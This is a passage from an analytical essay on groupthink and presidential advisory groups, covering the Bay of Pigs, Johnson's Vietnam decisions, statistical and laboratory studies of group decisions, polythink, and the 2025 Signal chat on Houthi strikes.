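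This belief would have made the invasion look much safer. Suppose the exiles had a 30 percent chance of winning alone. A planner who thought there was an 80 percent chance that Kennedy would rescue them from failure, and that a rescue was sure to work, would put the overall chance of success at 86 percent (30 percent plus 80 percent of the remaining 70). Kennedy, who meant what he said about American forces, would have been accepting a 30 percent chance while his planners recommended an 86 percent one, and they could all have agreed on the plan without noticing the difference.

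The exiles' political leader, José Miró Cardona, expected help. When Schlesinger and Berle told him on April 13 that no American troops would come, he replied, "This help must come." He later claimed that Berle had promised him at least 15,000 American soldiers, according to a CIA history of the Taylor inquiry.

But some of the planners' messages count against the theory. On April 13 the CIA told Hawkins that Kennedy would not send American forces under any conditions, and asked whether he had changed his opinion of the exile brigade. Hawkins replied that his confidence had grown, and that its officers expected only continued supplies. He may have meant this, or he may have wanted to protect an operation he had spent months preparing. Either way, his message largely removed Kennedy's remaining doubts.

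Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, reached a harsher verdict after interviewing officials for almost six months. According to the National Security Archive, he found that the CIA had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans would join the invaders, and that its officials let the White House believe success was still likely when they should have recommended stopping. Yet a planning paper of March 16, now in the National Archives, estimated that a quarter of the population would actively support a well-armed force that established itself in Cuba. Bissell's office disputed Kirkpatrick's conclusions.

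The historian Gleijeses (1995) examined the documents, interviewed people on both sides, and concluded that the White House and the CIA wrongly assumed they understood each other. This seems more plausible than a deliberate trap. It also helps explain why neither the Joint Chiefs' warning about reinforcements nor the loss of the escape route stopped the plan, since anyone who expected the Marines to intervene had little reason to worry about either.

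### Bolder than the advisers, or bolder than Kennedy?

The records allow only a rough estimate of any choice shift, by comparing what each person favored early in the year with what he favored in April.

| Person | January and February | April 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Pressed for alternatives to a full invasion | Preferred small landings, then wanted to use the whole force while hiding America's role |
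| Bissell | Wanted the Trinidad landing | Presented the Zapata plan |
| McNamara | Skeptical of the CIA plan | Approved the general idea |
| Rusk | Wanted to delay and seek support from other American states | Opposed the plan on April 4, then called it as good as anyone could devise |
| Mann | Argued against Bissell | Approved in general |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | Wanted an embargo first and a landing months later | Unclear |
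| Schlesinger | Against, but thought Kennedy might have to go ahead | Slightly against |

Early in the year, Bissell was the only person in the table who clearly wanted an early landing. By April, Kennedy had a plan that most of them accepted, though it was bolder than most had first wanted. This looks like a shift toward risk, whereas group polarization usually moves a group further in the direction most members already leaned, which here was toward caution.

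However, the plan they were judging had changed between February and April. Bundy told Kennedy in mid-March that he had been a skeptic, but that the CIA had made the landing quieter and was now close to a good answer. Mann and McNamara may also have changed their minds because the new plan reduced the political danger that had worried the State Department, rather than because of pressure from their colleagues. They were still wrong about the military danger, which the revisions had increased.

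Officials wrote the February opinions for the president, often on behalf of their departments, so these weren't secret ballots either. Bundy sent Kennedy the opposing papers by Bissell and Mann with a note, which the A-Mark Foundation reproduces: "Since I think you lean toward Mann's view, I have put Bissell on top." Bundy evidently wanted to make sure Kennedy read the side he was less inclined to favor. But an adviser who can guess the leader's opinion can also adjust his own to match it.

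Some evidence suggests that advisers made Kennedy bolder. He wanted to land the exiles in small units until Hawkins argued against it, and Hawkins's confident message on April 13 made him more willing to go ahead. But other advisers restrained him, as Rusk did with the dawn air strike. No one can say what Kennedy would have done with no advisers, because without them there would have been no plan and no brigade waiting in Guatemala. The documents that have appeared since 2025 don't settle the question. The most notable, a memorandum by Schlesinger that the government released in full in 2025, is about reorganizing the CIA after the failure.

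Kennedy came closest to deciding alone on April 14, when he gave the instruction to shrink the first air strike. Bissell had the impression that the president hadn't consulted the Joint Chiefs or McNamara. If Bissell was right, Kennedy made this change on his own, and it made the invasion harder to trace to the United States but also easier for Castro to defeat.

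## Vietnam and Lyndon Johnson's Tuesday lunches

Vietnam was another of Janis's main examples of groupthink. When Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963, about 16,000 American military advisers were helping South Vietnam fight communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. By 1968 more than half a million American troops were there. Johnson kept most of Kennedy's senior advisers, and they escalated the war over several years, so Stern's newgroup syndrome can't explain much of what they did.

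Like Kennedy, Johnson was a leader with advisers, and from early 1964 he discussed the war with a few of these men at a regular Tuesday lunch. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*, he relied on the lunch instead of the National Security Council, the official body for such questions, which he convened irregularly.

### Who came to lunch

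The core members were Rusk, McNamara and the national security adviser, who was McGeorge Bundy until early 1966 and then Walt Rostow. The president's press secretary usually came too. Bromley Smith, the Council's executive secretary, recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview I* (1969) that the group grew gradually, with someone suggesting the chairman of the Joint Chiefs be added and the head of the CIA joining later. The chairman, General Earle Wheeler, did not attend regularly for most of the war. Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, found that Wheeler went to an average of three lunches per quarter during the bombing of North Vietnam. By early 1968 he was attending much more often.

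In May 1967 Benjamin Read, who ran the State Department's executive secretariat, described the lunches to journalists, whose notes survive as the National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967). Read and Rostow put together the agenda, which usually had about a dozen items. McNamara tended to phone in his items at the last moment. Nobody took notes at the lunches. Afterward Rusk told Read the results in "bits and pieces" and never revealed what he himself had argued.

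Regular notes began that July, when Tom Johnson, a White House press aide, started attending. The National Archives' *Tom Johnson's Notes of Meetings* (2024) lists notes for some 45 Tuesday lunches, several of which took place on other days. The typed notes opened to researchers in 1991, seven years after the historian David Humphrey published *Tuesday Lunch at the Johnson White House: A Preliminary Assessment*.

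Officials just below the cabinet could be badly informed. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, was the assistant secretary of state for East Asia. In October 1965, according to the State Department, he had to learn from a Defense Department official that Rusk, McNamara and his own brother had reached some decision about a pause in the bombing. In December 1966 American planes bombed the Hanoi area while diplomats were exploring peace talks through Warsaw. William Bundy implied to the journalists that the raid had surprised him and Rusk.

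Smith thought the benefits of secrecy outweighed its drawbacks. Rusk spoke frankly at the lunches but not in larger meetings, because his remarks there often appeared in a newspaper a few days later. A cabinet secretary could also concede a point without embarrassment, since no aides were present to pass him notes. These advantages were real, but the lunches excluded the aides, who were the people most likely to know facts that nobody else at the table knew. Groups find such facts hard to use even when someone present knows them.

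### Grading the targets

The lunch group also approved bombing targets. Parks, a severe critic of the White House, describes a long chain of reviews. Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets, the Joint Chiefs reviewed them, McNamara's civilian staff revised the estimates, and the State Department checked that a raid would not disrupt diplomacy. The Joint Chiefs often left out targets they expected the White House to reject.

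At the lunch, a single sheet of paper for each target listed its military value, the risk to American pilots, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners such as Soviet sailors. Each man graded the target on these four points. Someone averaged the grades, and Johnson chose after looking at the averages. This is unusually close to a laboratory procedure, and a full set of the grades would show how often Johnson was bolder than his average adviser.

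The surviving records suggest that the lunches restrained the bombing more than they encouraged it. At a lunch in September 1965, McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit missile sites and airfields near Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border. Califano (1965) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that McNamara called this a significant escalation and advised waiting. Rusk agreed, and also wanted to limit attacks on two bridges near China to one day each. Johnson approved the limit. The Joint Chiefs asked repeatedly for permission to bomb Phuc Yen, the main base for North Vietnam's fighter jets, and did not get it until October 1967.

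Parks thinks this caution was a disaster, because the slow pace gave North Vietnam time to build up its air defenses. Even if he is right, the men at the lunch were more cautious than the generals who did not attend.

### July 1965

The most important decision of the war, to send American ground troops, grew out of smaller ones. On February 7, 1965, McGeorge Bundy urged a "policy of sustained reprisal" against North Vietnam, in a memorandum that the historian KC Johnson reproduces in *History 3442*. Regular bombing began on March 2. Six days later, Marines landed at Da Nang to protect the air base. They were the first American ground combat units in the country. McNamara later said the bombing had "unexpectedly triggered" the use of ground troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*.

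In June the American commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, reported that the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse and asked for 44 battalions, 34 of them American. Johnson's advisers gave him several choices.

| Adviser | Proposal in July 1965 |
|---|---|
| George Ball, under secretary of state | Stop at the 72,000 troops already announced and seek a compromise that would let the United States leave |
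| William Bundy | Hold on with about 85,000 and see how they performed |
| McNamara | Send about 175,000, call up about 235,000 reservists and expect to need more in 1966 |
| The Joint Chiefs | Send the troops and bomb the North much harder |

Ball had opposed the war for months. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the reasons for fighting it, which Johnson did not see until the following February. In a paper dated July 1, 1965, he warned that American soldiers could not win a guerrilla war in the jungle among a population that would not help them. He also predicted how the government would trap itself: "Once we suffer large casualties, we will have started a well-nigh irreversible process."

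McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson this paper and the rival ones with a covering note. In it, he guessed that Johnson would want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal", which would leave a choice between his brother William's plan and McNamara's.

On July 21 Johnson did listen closely to dissent. After Ball objected at a morning meeting, Johnson brought everyone back that afternoon so that Ball could make his full case. Johnson asked whether other countries would see the United States as a paper tiger if it withdrew. Ball replied that it would be worse to show that the strongest power in the world couldn't defeat guerrillas. The next day the head of the Marine Corps, General Wallace Greene, told Johnson that winning would take five years and 500,000 troops.

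Smith knew of no other occasion when a president had called a meeting solely to hear the case against a policy. He insisted that the decision was still open. But on July 17 Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, had cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to approve all 34 American battalions. Johnson could have changed his mind in the four days before Ball spoke, but he had at least a strong preference.

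On July 28 Johnson announced that the force would rise from 75,000 to 125,000 and that he would send more troops later if commanders needed them. He refused to call up the reserves. By the end of the year about 184,000 Americans were in Vietnam, so he had accepted McNamara's numbers while making the decision look smaller than it was.

### The vice president's memorandum

Vice President Hubert Humphrey (no relation to the historian) suffered more for his dissent than Ball did. In February 1965 he told a meeting that he doubted the wisdom of bombing North Vietnam while the Soviet premier was visiting Hanoi, and then sent Johnson a memorandum mainly about politics. He argued that Johnson, having just won a huge election victory, could withdraw in 1965 at the least political risk, and that if the war grew, the opposition would come from the president's own party.

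Johnson shut Humphrey out of discussions of Vietnam for about a year. He let him back in after Humphrey toured Asia in early 1966 and came home a public supporter of the war. The other advisers could infer that opposing the war might get them excluded too. Smith, who defended the lunches as a place for frank disagreement, admitted that when a man comes close to opposing a president, "the whole question of whether a man continues to serve arises."

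Ball may have kept his place because he defended the policy in public and objected only in private. Johnson also called Ball his devil's advocate, which suggested that Ball was arguing against the war out of duty, although he believed his own arguments.

### Janis and the domesticated dissenters

Janis described this with a phrase from James Thomson, a former official who had written about the "domestication of dissenters". On this account, a doubter can stay in the group as long as he objects only to details. His colleagues feel they have heard the other side, and he feels he has done his duty. Johnson would greet his press secretary, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" when he arrived at a meeting, which was friendly enough but also let everyone know what Moyers was going to say.

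Ball's later remarks fit the description, since he was now arguing about where to bomb. When Johnson considered resuming the bombing after a pause in early 1966, Ball asked for more time and advised great care around Hanoi and Haiphong, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*.

Janis thought the men around Johnson had become so close that they protected one another from doubt, and Read's description in 1967 partly supports him. The journalists' notes describe the lunch group as "tired men" so comfortable together that bringing in anyone else was an effort. Read also thought Johnson heard fewer opposing arguments than he had when McGeorge Bundy and Moyers were there, because they had collected objections from junior officials and passed them to the president. Rostow was more of an advocate for the war.

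But according to the same notes, McNamara hated Rostow, which is hard to reconcile with a cozy group. Fear of Johnson explains some of the silence better than affection does. Chester Cooper, a member of Bundy's staff, later wrote that he used to imagine himself rising in a meeting to tell the president that he definitely did not agree. Then Johnson would ask for his opinion, and he would hear himself say, "Yes, Mr. President, I agree." Like Schlesinger in 1961, Cooper knew he disagreed and hid it, which is not groupthink in Janis's sense.

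### Did Johnson know what he was choosing?

In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue that the system worked, in that presidents heard the main options and received fairly realistic warnings. Successive presidents agreed that South Vietnam must not fall to communism but doubted that they could win without unacceptable sacrifices, so each did roughly the minimum needed to avoid losing while he was in office. Gelb and Betts attribute the policy's failure to a mistaken goal, not to advisers deceiving themselves about the odds.

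Johnson's own words support this. In May 1964, more than a year before the troop decision, he told McGeorge Bundy by telephone that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out. His advisers did not have to talk him into either opinion. They also disagreed a good deal about methods. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the Joint Chiefs wanted a dramatic bombing campaign, while most of the civilians wanted one that built up gradually.

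But Gelb and Betts probably credit the government with too much foresight. William Bundy told the journalists that officials had meticulously planned the decision to bomb the North and send combat troops, but had not foreseen how much fighting the troops would have to do. He thought most people had expected the bombing to change Hanoi's mind sooner. General Greene's accurate estimate reached Johnson, but it was one forecast among many, and Johnson may not have believed it.

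John Burke and Fred Greenstein found a more serious fault in the procedure. In *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), they compare Johnson with Eisenhower, who decided in 1954 not to rescue the French army besieged at Dien Bien Phu in northern Vietnam. Under Eisenhower's staff system, officials prepared papers for the National Security Council to debate. Kennedy largely dismantled that system. Smith recalled that Johnson often asked for a Council meeting every other week, but nobody still had the job of preparing papers worth discussing. Burke and Greenstein argue that, as a result, Johnson's advisers talked past one another, and nobody made McNamara and Ball answer each other's strongest points in any depth.

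The comparison is instructive but inexact, because the situations may explain the difference between the two decisions better than the men's procedures do. In 1954 the war was still France's, Britain refused to join in, and the United States had just finished fighting in Korea. By July 1965 Johnson already had 75,000 troops in Vietnam and an ally about to collapse. Eisenhower himself, retired and without a staff system, was by then urging Johnson to use whatever force he needed.

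David Barrett thinks that critics have exaggerated how narrow Johnson's advice was. Johnson heard from Ball and the vice president, from skeptical senators such as Mike Mansfield and Richard Russell, and from Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer who told him in July 1965 that the war could kill 50,000 Americans. These contacts are hard to count. Burke and Greenstein, relying on the official diary, reported that Johnson had no private meeting with Russell between early February and late July 1965. But according to Russell's own papers, he was at the White House and on the presidential yacht on several evenings in those months.

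Barrett's evidence shows that Johnson had access to dissent, but that access matters less if Johnson had already made up his mind. Barrett warns in *Doing “Tuesday Lunch” at Lyndon Johnson's White House* (1991) that even rich archives may not settle arguments about what caused a decision.

In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall puts the responsibility on Johnson. He argues that Johnson had a real chance to leave, because most American allies, the Democratic leaders in the Senate and much of the press had doubts about a larger war, and public opinion was not yet fixed. Logevall thinks Johnson went ahead largely because he saw defeat as a personal humiliation. This explains why Humphrey's memorandum failed even though it offered Johnson the political argument he might have been expected to want. Kramer's reappraisal of groupthink similarly points to both presidents' fear of political loss.

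### Escalation of commitment

People often put more into a failing course because of what they have already put in, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. It doesn't require a group. The psychologist Barry Staw studied it in individuals in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), whose title alludes to a protest song about Vietnam. Business students individually played an executive who invests research money in one of a company's two divisions. Some learned that the division they chose had done badly, and then had another $20 million to divide between the two. They gave their original choice about $13 million on average. Students who had not made the first choice themselves, or whose choice had done well, gave the previously funded division about $9 million.

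Ball's warning about casualties describes a related problem that would affect even someone who ignored past losses. Suppose a president would lose 100 units of prestige by withdrawing now, and 30 by fighting for another year with a 25 percent chance of success. If he plans to withdraw after a failed year, he would lose 105 on average by fighting on (30 plus three-quarters of 100), so he should withdraw now. But suppose thousands of deaths have raised the loss from withdrawing to 150. He would now lose 142.5 on average by fighting another year, so he fights on, though his chance of winning is no better than before.

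Groups in earlier experiments were more likely than individuals to keep funding a failing project. Johnson's cautious advisers also lost influence through false alarms. Whenever they warned that a new step might bring China into the war and China stayed out, their next warning carried less weight. Read agreed with the journalists that this had weakened the cautious advisers, but asked who could be sure which step would be "the final straw". A lone president might also discount the danger after his own false alarms, but in a group the others could stop listening to the particular people who had raised them.

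If responsibility for the first choice feeds escalation, replacing the people who made it should help. In 1968 Johnson replaced one of them.

### March 1968

At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities all over South Vietnam during Tet, the lunar new year. They suffered heavy losses, but the scale of the attacks shocked Americans who had heard that the war was going well. Wheeler returned from Vietnam in late February with a request for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson asked Clifford, who was about to succeed McNamara as secretary of defense, to review it.

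Clifford had supported the war since Johnson overruled him in 1965. He now asked the Joint Chiefs whether 206,000 troops would be enough, how long they would need and whether the enemy could match them. Nobody could tell him. His committee's report of March 4 was still cautious, recommending that Johnson send about 22,000 troops soon and postpone a decision on the rest. But the lack of answers had turned Clifford against the war, and he spent the rest of the month trying to persuade Johnson.

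Rusk, whom few people considered a dove, suggested in early March that the United States stop bombing most of North Vietnam. Bad weather would limit the raids there for weeks anyway, so the military would lose little by stopping them. On March 12, Johnson only narrowly beat an antiwar senator in the New Hampshire primary, and four days later Robert Kennedy entered the race against him.

The Wise Men, a group of outside advisers, met on March 25 and 26. Most were retired officials and generals, including the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. In November nearly all of them had told Johnson to continue the war, but this time most favored steps toward getting out. DocsTeach's *The Wise Men* (1968) lists Ball and McGeorge Bundy, who had both left government, among those at lunch with the president on March 26. Bundy, who had predicted in 1965 that Johnson would reject Ball's advice, told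 the president that he now agreed with much of it.

The Wise Men had changed their minds partly because of what they heard the evening before from Philip Habib of the State Department, George Carver of the CIA and General William DePuy. Johnson was startled enough to ask for the briefing himself, and Tom Johnson's notes list a briefing by Carver and DePuy on March 27. Officials of their rank did not normally attend the Tuesday lunch.

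On March 31 Johnson announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam and would not run for reelection. He sent only about 13,500 more troops. The Wise Men probably made him readier to change course, but he had turned against the full troop request before they met, and the bombing halt was originally Rusk's idea. The election, the cost of the war and the shock of Tet also gave him reasons to change course.

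### Did the advisers make the difference?

The strongest evidence that the group drove the escalation comes from early 1965. In late January, McGeorge Bundy and McNamara jointly told Johnson that his policy was leading to defeat and that he must choose between more force and negotiation. They favored force. Johnson had put off regular bombing for months, and without their pressure he might have put it off longer. But he also had his own views on how to escalate. The previous December, he had told his ambassador in Saigon that he doubted air power could win the war and would look more favorably on sending ground troops.

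By July Johnson needed less persuading. In the meetings after Vance's cable, he seems mostly to have been seeking approval for a decision he had already made, and to have given Ball an afternoon to show that he had considered everything. His advisers could still influence him, since a united recommendation to leave would have been much harder to reject than Ball's alone. But Johnson had helped to prevent one by shutting out his vice president.

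At the lunches, Rusk and McNamara usually slowed the bombing that the Joint Chiefs wanted. They could do this because Johnson shared their fear of war with China. Johnson was more cautious than either McNamara or the Joint Chiefs about calling up the reserves. They wanted a call-up, which would have shown the country how large a war it was entering, but he refused because he feared the debate in Congress would ruin his domestic program.

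## Counting across many crises

Janis studied the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam because they had turned out badly, and he compared the failures he studied with only two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. This makes it hard to tell whether the behavior he described causes bad decisions or is just what officials do in meetings. Suppose governments make 100 major decisions, of which 40 fail, and someone at the table hides his doubts in 32 of the failures and 48 of the 60 successes. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so self-censorship doesn't help predict which decisions will fail, though it would look dangerous to someone who studied only the failures.

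Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the group made it badly, according to evidence cited in *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993). Aldag and Fuller also criticize an attempt to measure groupthink in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Two researchers found 88 relevant statements in the official report on the accident, and twice as many pointed toward groupthink as against it. The ratio rose during the last day before the launch. But opinions converge before most decisions, good or bad, and the researchers admitted they had no other decision to compare with this one.

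In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley checked each of Janis's cases for eight supposed causes of groupthink. Every case, including the successes, involved a close-knit group under threat, so closeness and threat could not explain why some decisions went wrong. Pearl Harbor, which Janis blamed on groupthink, had three of the eight causes, while the Marshall Plan, one of the successes, had four. In the groupthink cases, the other six causes were present slightly more often than absent, but without the Watergate cover-up they were present 15 times and absent 15 times.

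McCauley also asked whether members had been convinced or had merely gone along. He concluded that in two cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members had merely gone along. This fits what Schlesinger and Cooper wrote about their own silence.

### Scoring many crises

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973, in order to include successes as well as failures. They scored each decision for the seven faults that Janis expected groupthink to produce, such as ignoring alternatives. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Decisions with more faults tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

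This is better evidence than a collection of fiascoes, but it supports only the last step in Janis's theory. A group may ignore alternatives because its members want to stay friends, or because they are tired, badly informed or in a hurry. Having separate experts rate the outcomes also can't remove hindsight from the histories that researchers use to score the process.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that new evidence had shown the sources for even the best-documented of the 19 cases, the missile crisis, to be incomplete. He questioned both the conclusions and the criteria for a good process. A coder who relied on early accounts, for example, could have missed that Kennedy kept most of ExCom in the dark about his promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with an article on the quality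 of decision-making in that crisis. Rescoring one of the 19 cases would probably not overturn the overall pattern. The larger worry is that the sources for the other 18 may be just as incomplete and that nobody has checked them as closely.

Tetlock, Peterson and their co-authors (1992) used a more structured method, the Q-sort, in *Assessing political group dynamics*. A coder reads a historian's account and sorts a fixed set of statements about the group by how well each describes it. The researchers then compare the result with the patterns that ideal cases of groupthink and of careful decision-making would produce. They did this for Janis's seven cases and three others.

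The results confirmed Janis's classification of his own cases and also placed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler under groupthink. But the decisions to launch two American military rescues looked more careful than not, though both operations went badly. In 1975 President Ford sent Marines to recover the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship Cambodian forces had seized, and in 1980 President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran. An earlier, more casual study had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the Iran decision, which suggests how easily coders can find them when they know the decision failed.

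The researchers also estimated how strongly the parts of the theory were connected. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, reports that faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted a push for agreement, which in turn predicted the symptoms of groupthink and then poor decision-making. Closeness and a stressful situation predicted very little. However, ten decisions are a small sample for estimating so many connections, and historians wrote their accounts of them knowing the outcomes.

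The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow reached similar conclusions in *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which built on the study of 19 crises by looking for the causes of the faults. They identified five: leaders without a tradition of impartiality, a lack of methodical procedures, an inflated opinion of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure to conform. Recent failure and similarity among members did not matter. The evidence for the last three causes is weaker than it appears, because judging a group closed-minded is nearly the same as judging that it ignored alternatives.

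Schafer and Crichlow then examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002). They used case histories to code how each group had worked, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Group structure and information handling both predicted the outcomes for national interests and international conflict. Stress and lack of time hardly mattered. Their later *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* extended the work to 39 cases and added leaders' personalities.

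### Groupthink in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid hindsight by creating the conditions for groupthink and then observing the results. Esser reviewed eleven such experiments. In one from 1977, Flowers asked teams of students to solve a school staffing crisis. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers, and she trained the leaders either to invite ideas or to press for their own. Teams whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while friendship among the members made no difference.

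In 1985 Leana found that students who had not worked together before held back more information than those who had, the opposite of what Janis predicted about closeness. This fits Stern's view that new groups are the most reluctant to object. Leana also found that groups with a directive leader usually adopted the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. A leader who wants to know what his advisers think should therefore be wary of giving his own opinion first.

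A summary of nine studies found no overall link between closeness among members and the quality of a group's decisions, but the data suggested that large groups held together by personal liking might decide worse. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues told some groups that if they did badly, a video of them would be shown in training classes. Close groups under this threat made poor decisions, but they did better if they had an excuse ready for failing. Perhaps closeness does harm mainly when members are afraid that the group will look foolish.

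Aldag and Fuller are not persuaded even by the findings on leadership, because a leader who presses for his own plan and discourages discussion will almost by definition hear fewer alternatives. They add that no experiment had tested the whole groupthink theory, that no study had confirmed every part it tested, and that the participants were all students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

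In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), the psychologist Robert Baron suggested why these tests keep failing to show that closeness matters. He argued that self-censorship, false consensus and contempt for outsiders are common in ordinary groups, even among near-strangers with little at stake. On his account, for these behaviors to appear, members need only identify with the group, share a view about what its members should think, and doubt that they could find the answer alone. If so, experimenters who compare close groups with loose ones may be comparing groups that all have the problem. But behavior that is also common in successful groups cannot by itself explain why others fail.

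If structure predicts outcomes and closeness doesn't, Janis's advice is better supported than his explanation. It still seems sensible for a leader to hold back his opinion, invite outsiders and insist on an orderly review of the options. But these precautions would also help a ruler who decides alone. None of the studies of American crises included such a ruler for comparison, so they can show that some groups decide better than others, but not whether groups are bolder than individuals.

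### Leaders, groups and coalitions in 25 countries

Hermann and Hermann made that comparison directly. They used a database of 5,185 foreign policy actions by 25 countries from 1959 to 1968, and treated each action as one decision. The database included routine actions as well as crises, so the researchers had not chosen cases because they ended in failure. The United States was not among the 25 countries, so the study is a useful check on theories built from American cases.

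Hermann and Hermann compared predominant leaders such as Egypt's Nasser, single groups such as the Soviet Politburo after 1964, and sets of independent actors, such as the parties in a coalition, that needed one another's consent but answered to no common authority. Citing Stoner and the research on polarization, they predicted that single groups would behave most extremely, followed by predominant leaders and then independent actors.

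They measured hostility on a scale from 1 (friendly) to 3 (hostile). They counted both symbolic statements and irreversible steps, such as handing over resources, as extreme commitments. A third scale rated methods from 1 (purely diplomatic) to 3 (such as military or economic action without diplomacy).

| Who decided | Actions | Average hostility | Extreme commitments | Average method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
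| Predominant leader | 3,256 | 1.84 | 59% | 1.55 |
| Single group | 1,680 | 2.04 | 60% | 1.50 |
| Several independent actors | 249 | 1.70 | 61% | 1.78 |

Groups were more hostile toward other countries than leaders were, as predicted, but the gap of 0.2 is modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation between actions. Groups were no readier to use force or money. Their overall share of extreme commitments was practically the same as that of leaders, and they relied slightly more on diplomacy.

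Decisions also varied with how open leaders were to other views and how easily groups were likely to agree. Hermann and Hermann judged leaders' openness by how readily they recognized ambiguity and other points of view in press interviews. For groups, they asked specialists on each country eight questions about how easily the members were likely to agree. Less open leaders made more extreme commitments than more open ones. Groups likely to agree quickly had an average hostility of 2.11 and made extreme commitments 63 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for groups likely to disagree.

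Quick agreement did not lead to more forceful methods, though. Groups likely to agree quickly averaged 1.46 on the scale of methods, more diplomatic than groups likely to disagree. Hermann and Hermann had expected the reverse. They suggest that everyone can easily accept a diplomatic first step, while a proposal to use force starts an argument.

It would be risky to conclude that sharing power makes rulers more hostile. The groups included the governments of Canada and Switzerland, but also the communist leaderships of China and Czechoslovakia, whose hostility may have had more to do with the Cold War than with how they made decisions. The significance tests also treated thousands of actions as independent, although many came from the same government and concerned the same quarrels.

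Some countries changed type during the decade. The Politburo took over from Khrushchev in the Soviet Union, and a military council replaced Nkrumah in Ghana. Comparing each country before and after such a change would be a stronger test, though a coup changes much more than the number of people who decide.

Later work suggests that independent actors are less moderate than Hermann and Hermann expected. Beasley and Kaarbo (2014), in *Explaining Extremity in the Foreign Policies of Parliamentary Democracies*, compared coalition and single-party cabinets in more than 23,000 events from 1966 to 1989. They scored actions from −10 (most conflictual) to +10 (most cooperative) and measured extremity by ignoring the sign, so −8 and +8 were equally extreme. They weighted countries equally because Israel and West Germany accounted for more than three-quarters of the coalition events.

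Coalitions were more cooperative than single-party cabinets on average, but also more extreme. They were less extreme when they needed a small partner to keep their majority, which counts against the idea that small parties push coalitions to extremes by threatening to leave. Coalitions with fewer seats in parliament were more extreme and more conflictual, perhaps because their leaders wanted a foreign quarrel to distract from their weakness at home. Coalitions with more parties were more conflictual but not more extreme, which only partly supports the idea that sharing blame makes people reckless.

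### Too little agreement

A divided group can also decide badly. In *The Polythink Syndrome* (2016), the political scientists Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe polythink, in which members disagree so much that the group stalls, leaks, or settles for an option nobody will block. They place polythink and groupthink at opposite ends of a scale.

One of their cases is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, wanted about 40,000 more troops to protect the population and fight the Taliban. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would concentrate on al-Qaeda. Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador in Kabul, warned against a large increase. McChrystal's assessment and Eikenberry's cables reached the newspapers during the review. After about three months, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing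 them in July 2011.

Mintz and Wayne see the delay, the leaks and the compromise as signs of polythink. But Obama might have chosen much the same policy alone if he found both sides partly convincing. A compromise isn't necessarily a mistake either, and three months may be a reasonable time to take over a decision about a war. Polythink faces the same objection as groupthink if researchers look for it mainly in policies they already consider failures. With both terms, they can blame almost any failure on too much agreement or too little.

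A fair test would require researchers to predict the problem before they know the decision. Hermann and Hermann's eight questions could help, because they concern the group and not its performance. They cover its size, how equally power is divided, where members' loyalties lie, whether members share sources of information and basic beliefs, how they get along, how much they disagree about policy, and how they handle conflict. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, so totals range from 8 to 24. The median group scored 13.

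A low score would predict hasty agreement, and a high score would predict stalemate or a weak compromise. Researchers would also need members' private opinions. If these differ but the meeting sounds unanimous, someone is hiding a disagreement, possibly because of groupthink or fear of the leader. If members disagree openly and the group keeps postponing a decision or chooses something none of them favors, polythink is more likely. If members agreed in private from the start, the group may still be wrong, but neither groupthink nor polythink explains why.

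### The Signal messages of March 2025

Rulers' conversations rarely become public while the rulers are in office. An exception came in March 2025, when President Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a group chat on the messaging app Signal. More than a dozen senior officials were using the chat to discuss air strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Goldberg published most of the messages later that month. They are in order and in the officials' own words, with nothing left out by a note-taker.

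On the morning of March 14, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "I think we are making a mistake." He argued that Europe depended on the shipping route much more than the United States, that the public might not understand the strikes, and that oil prices could rise. He preferred to wait a month. But he wrote that he was "willing to support the consensus of the team and keep these concerns to myself."

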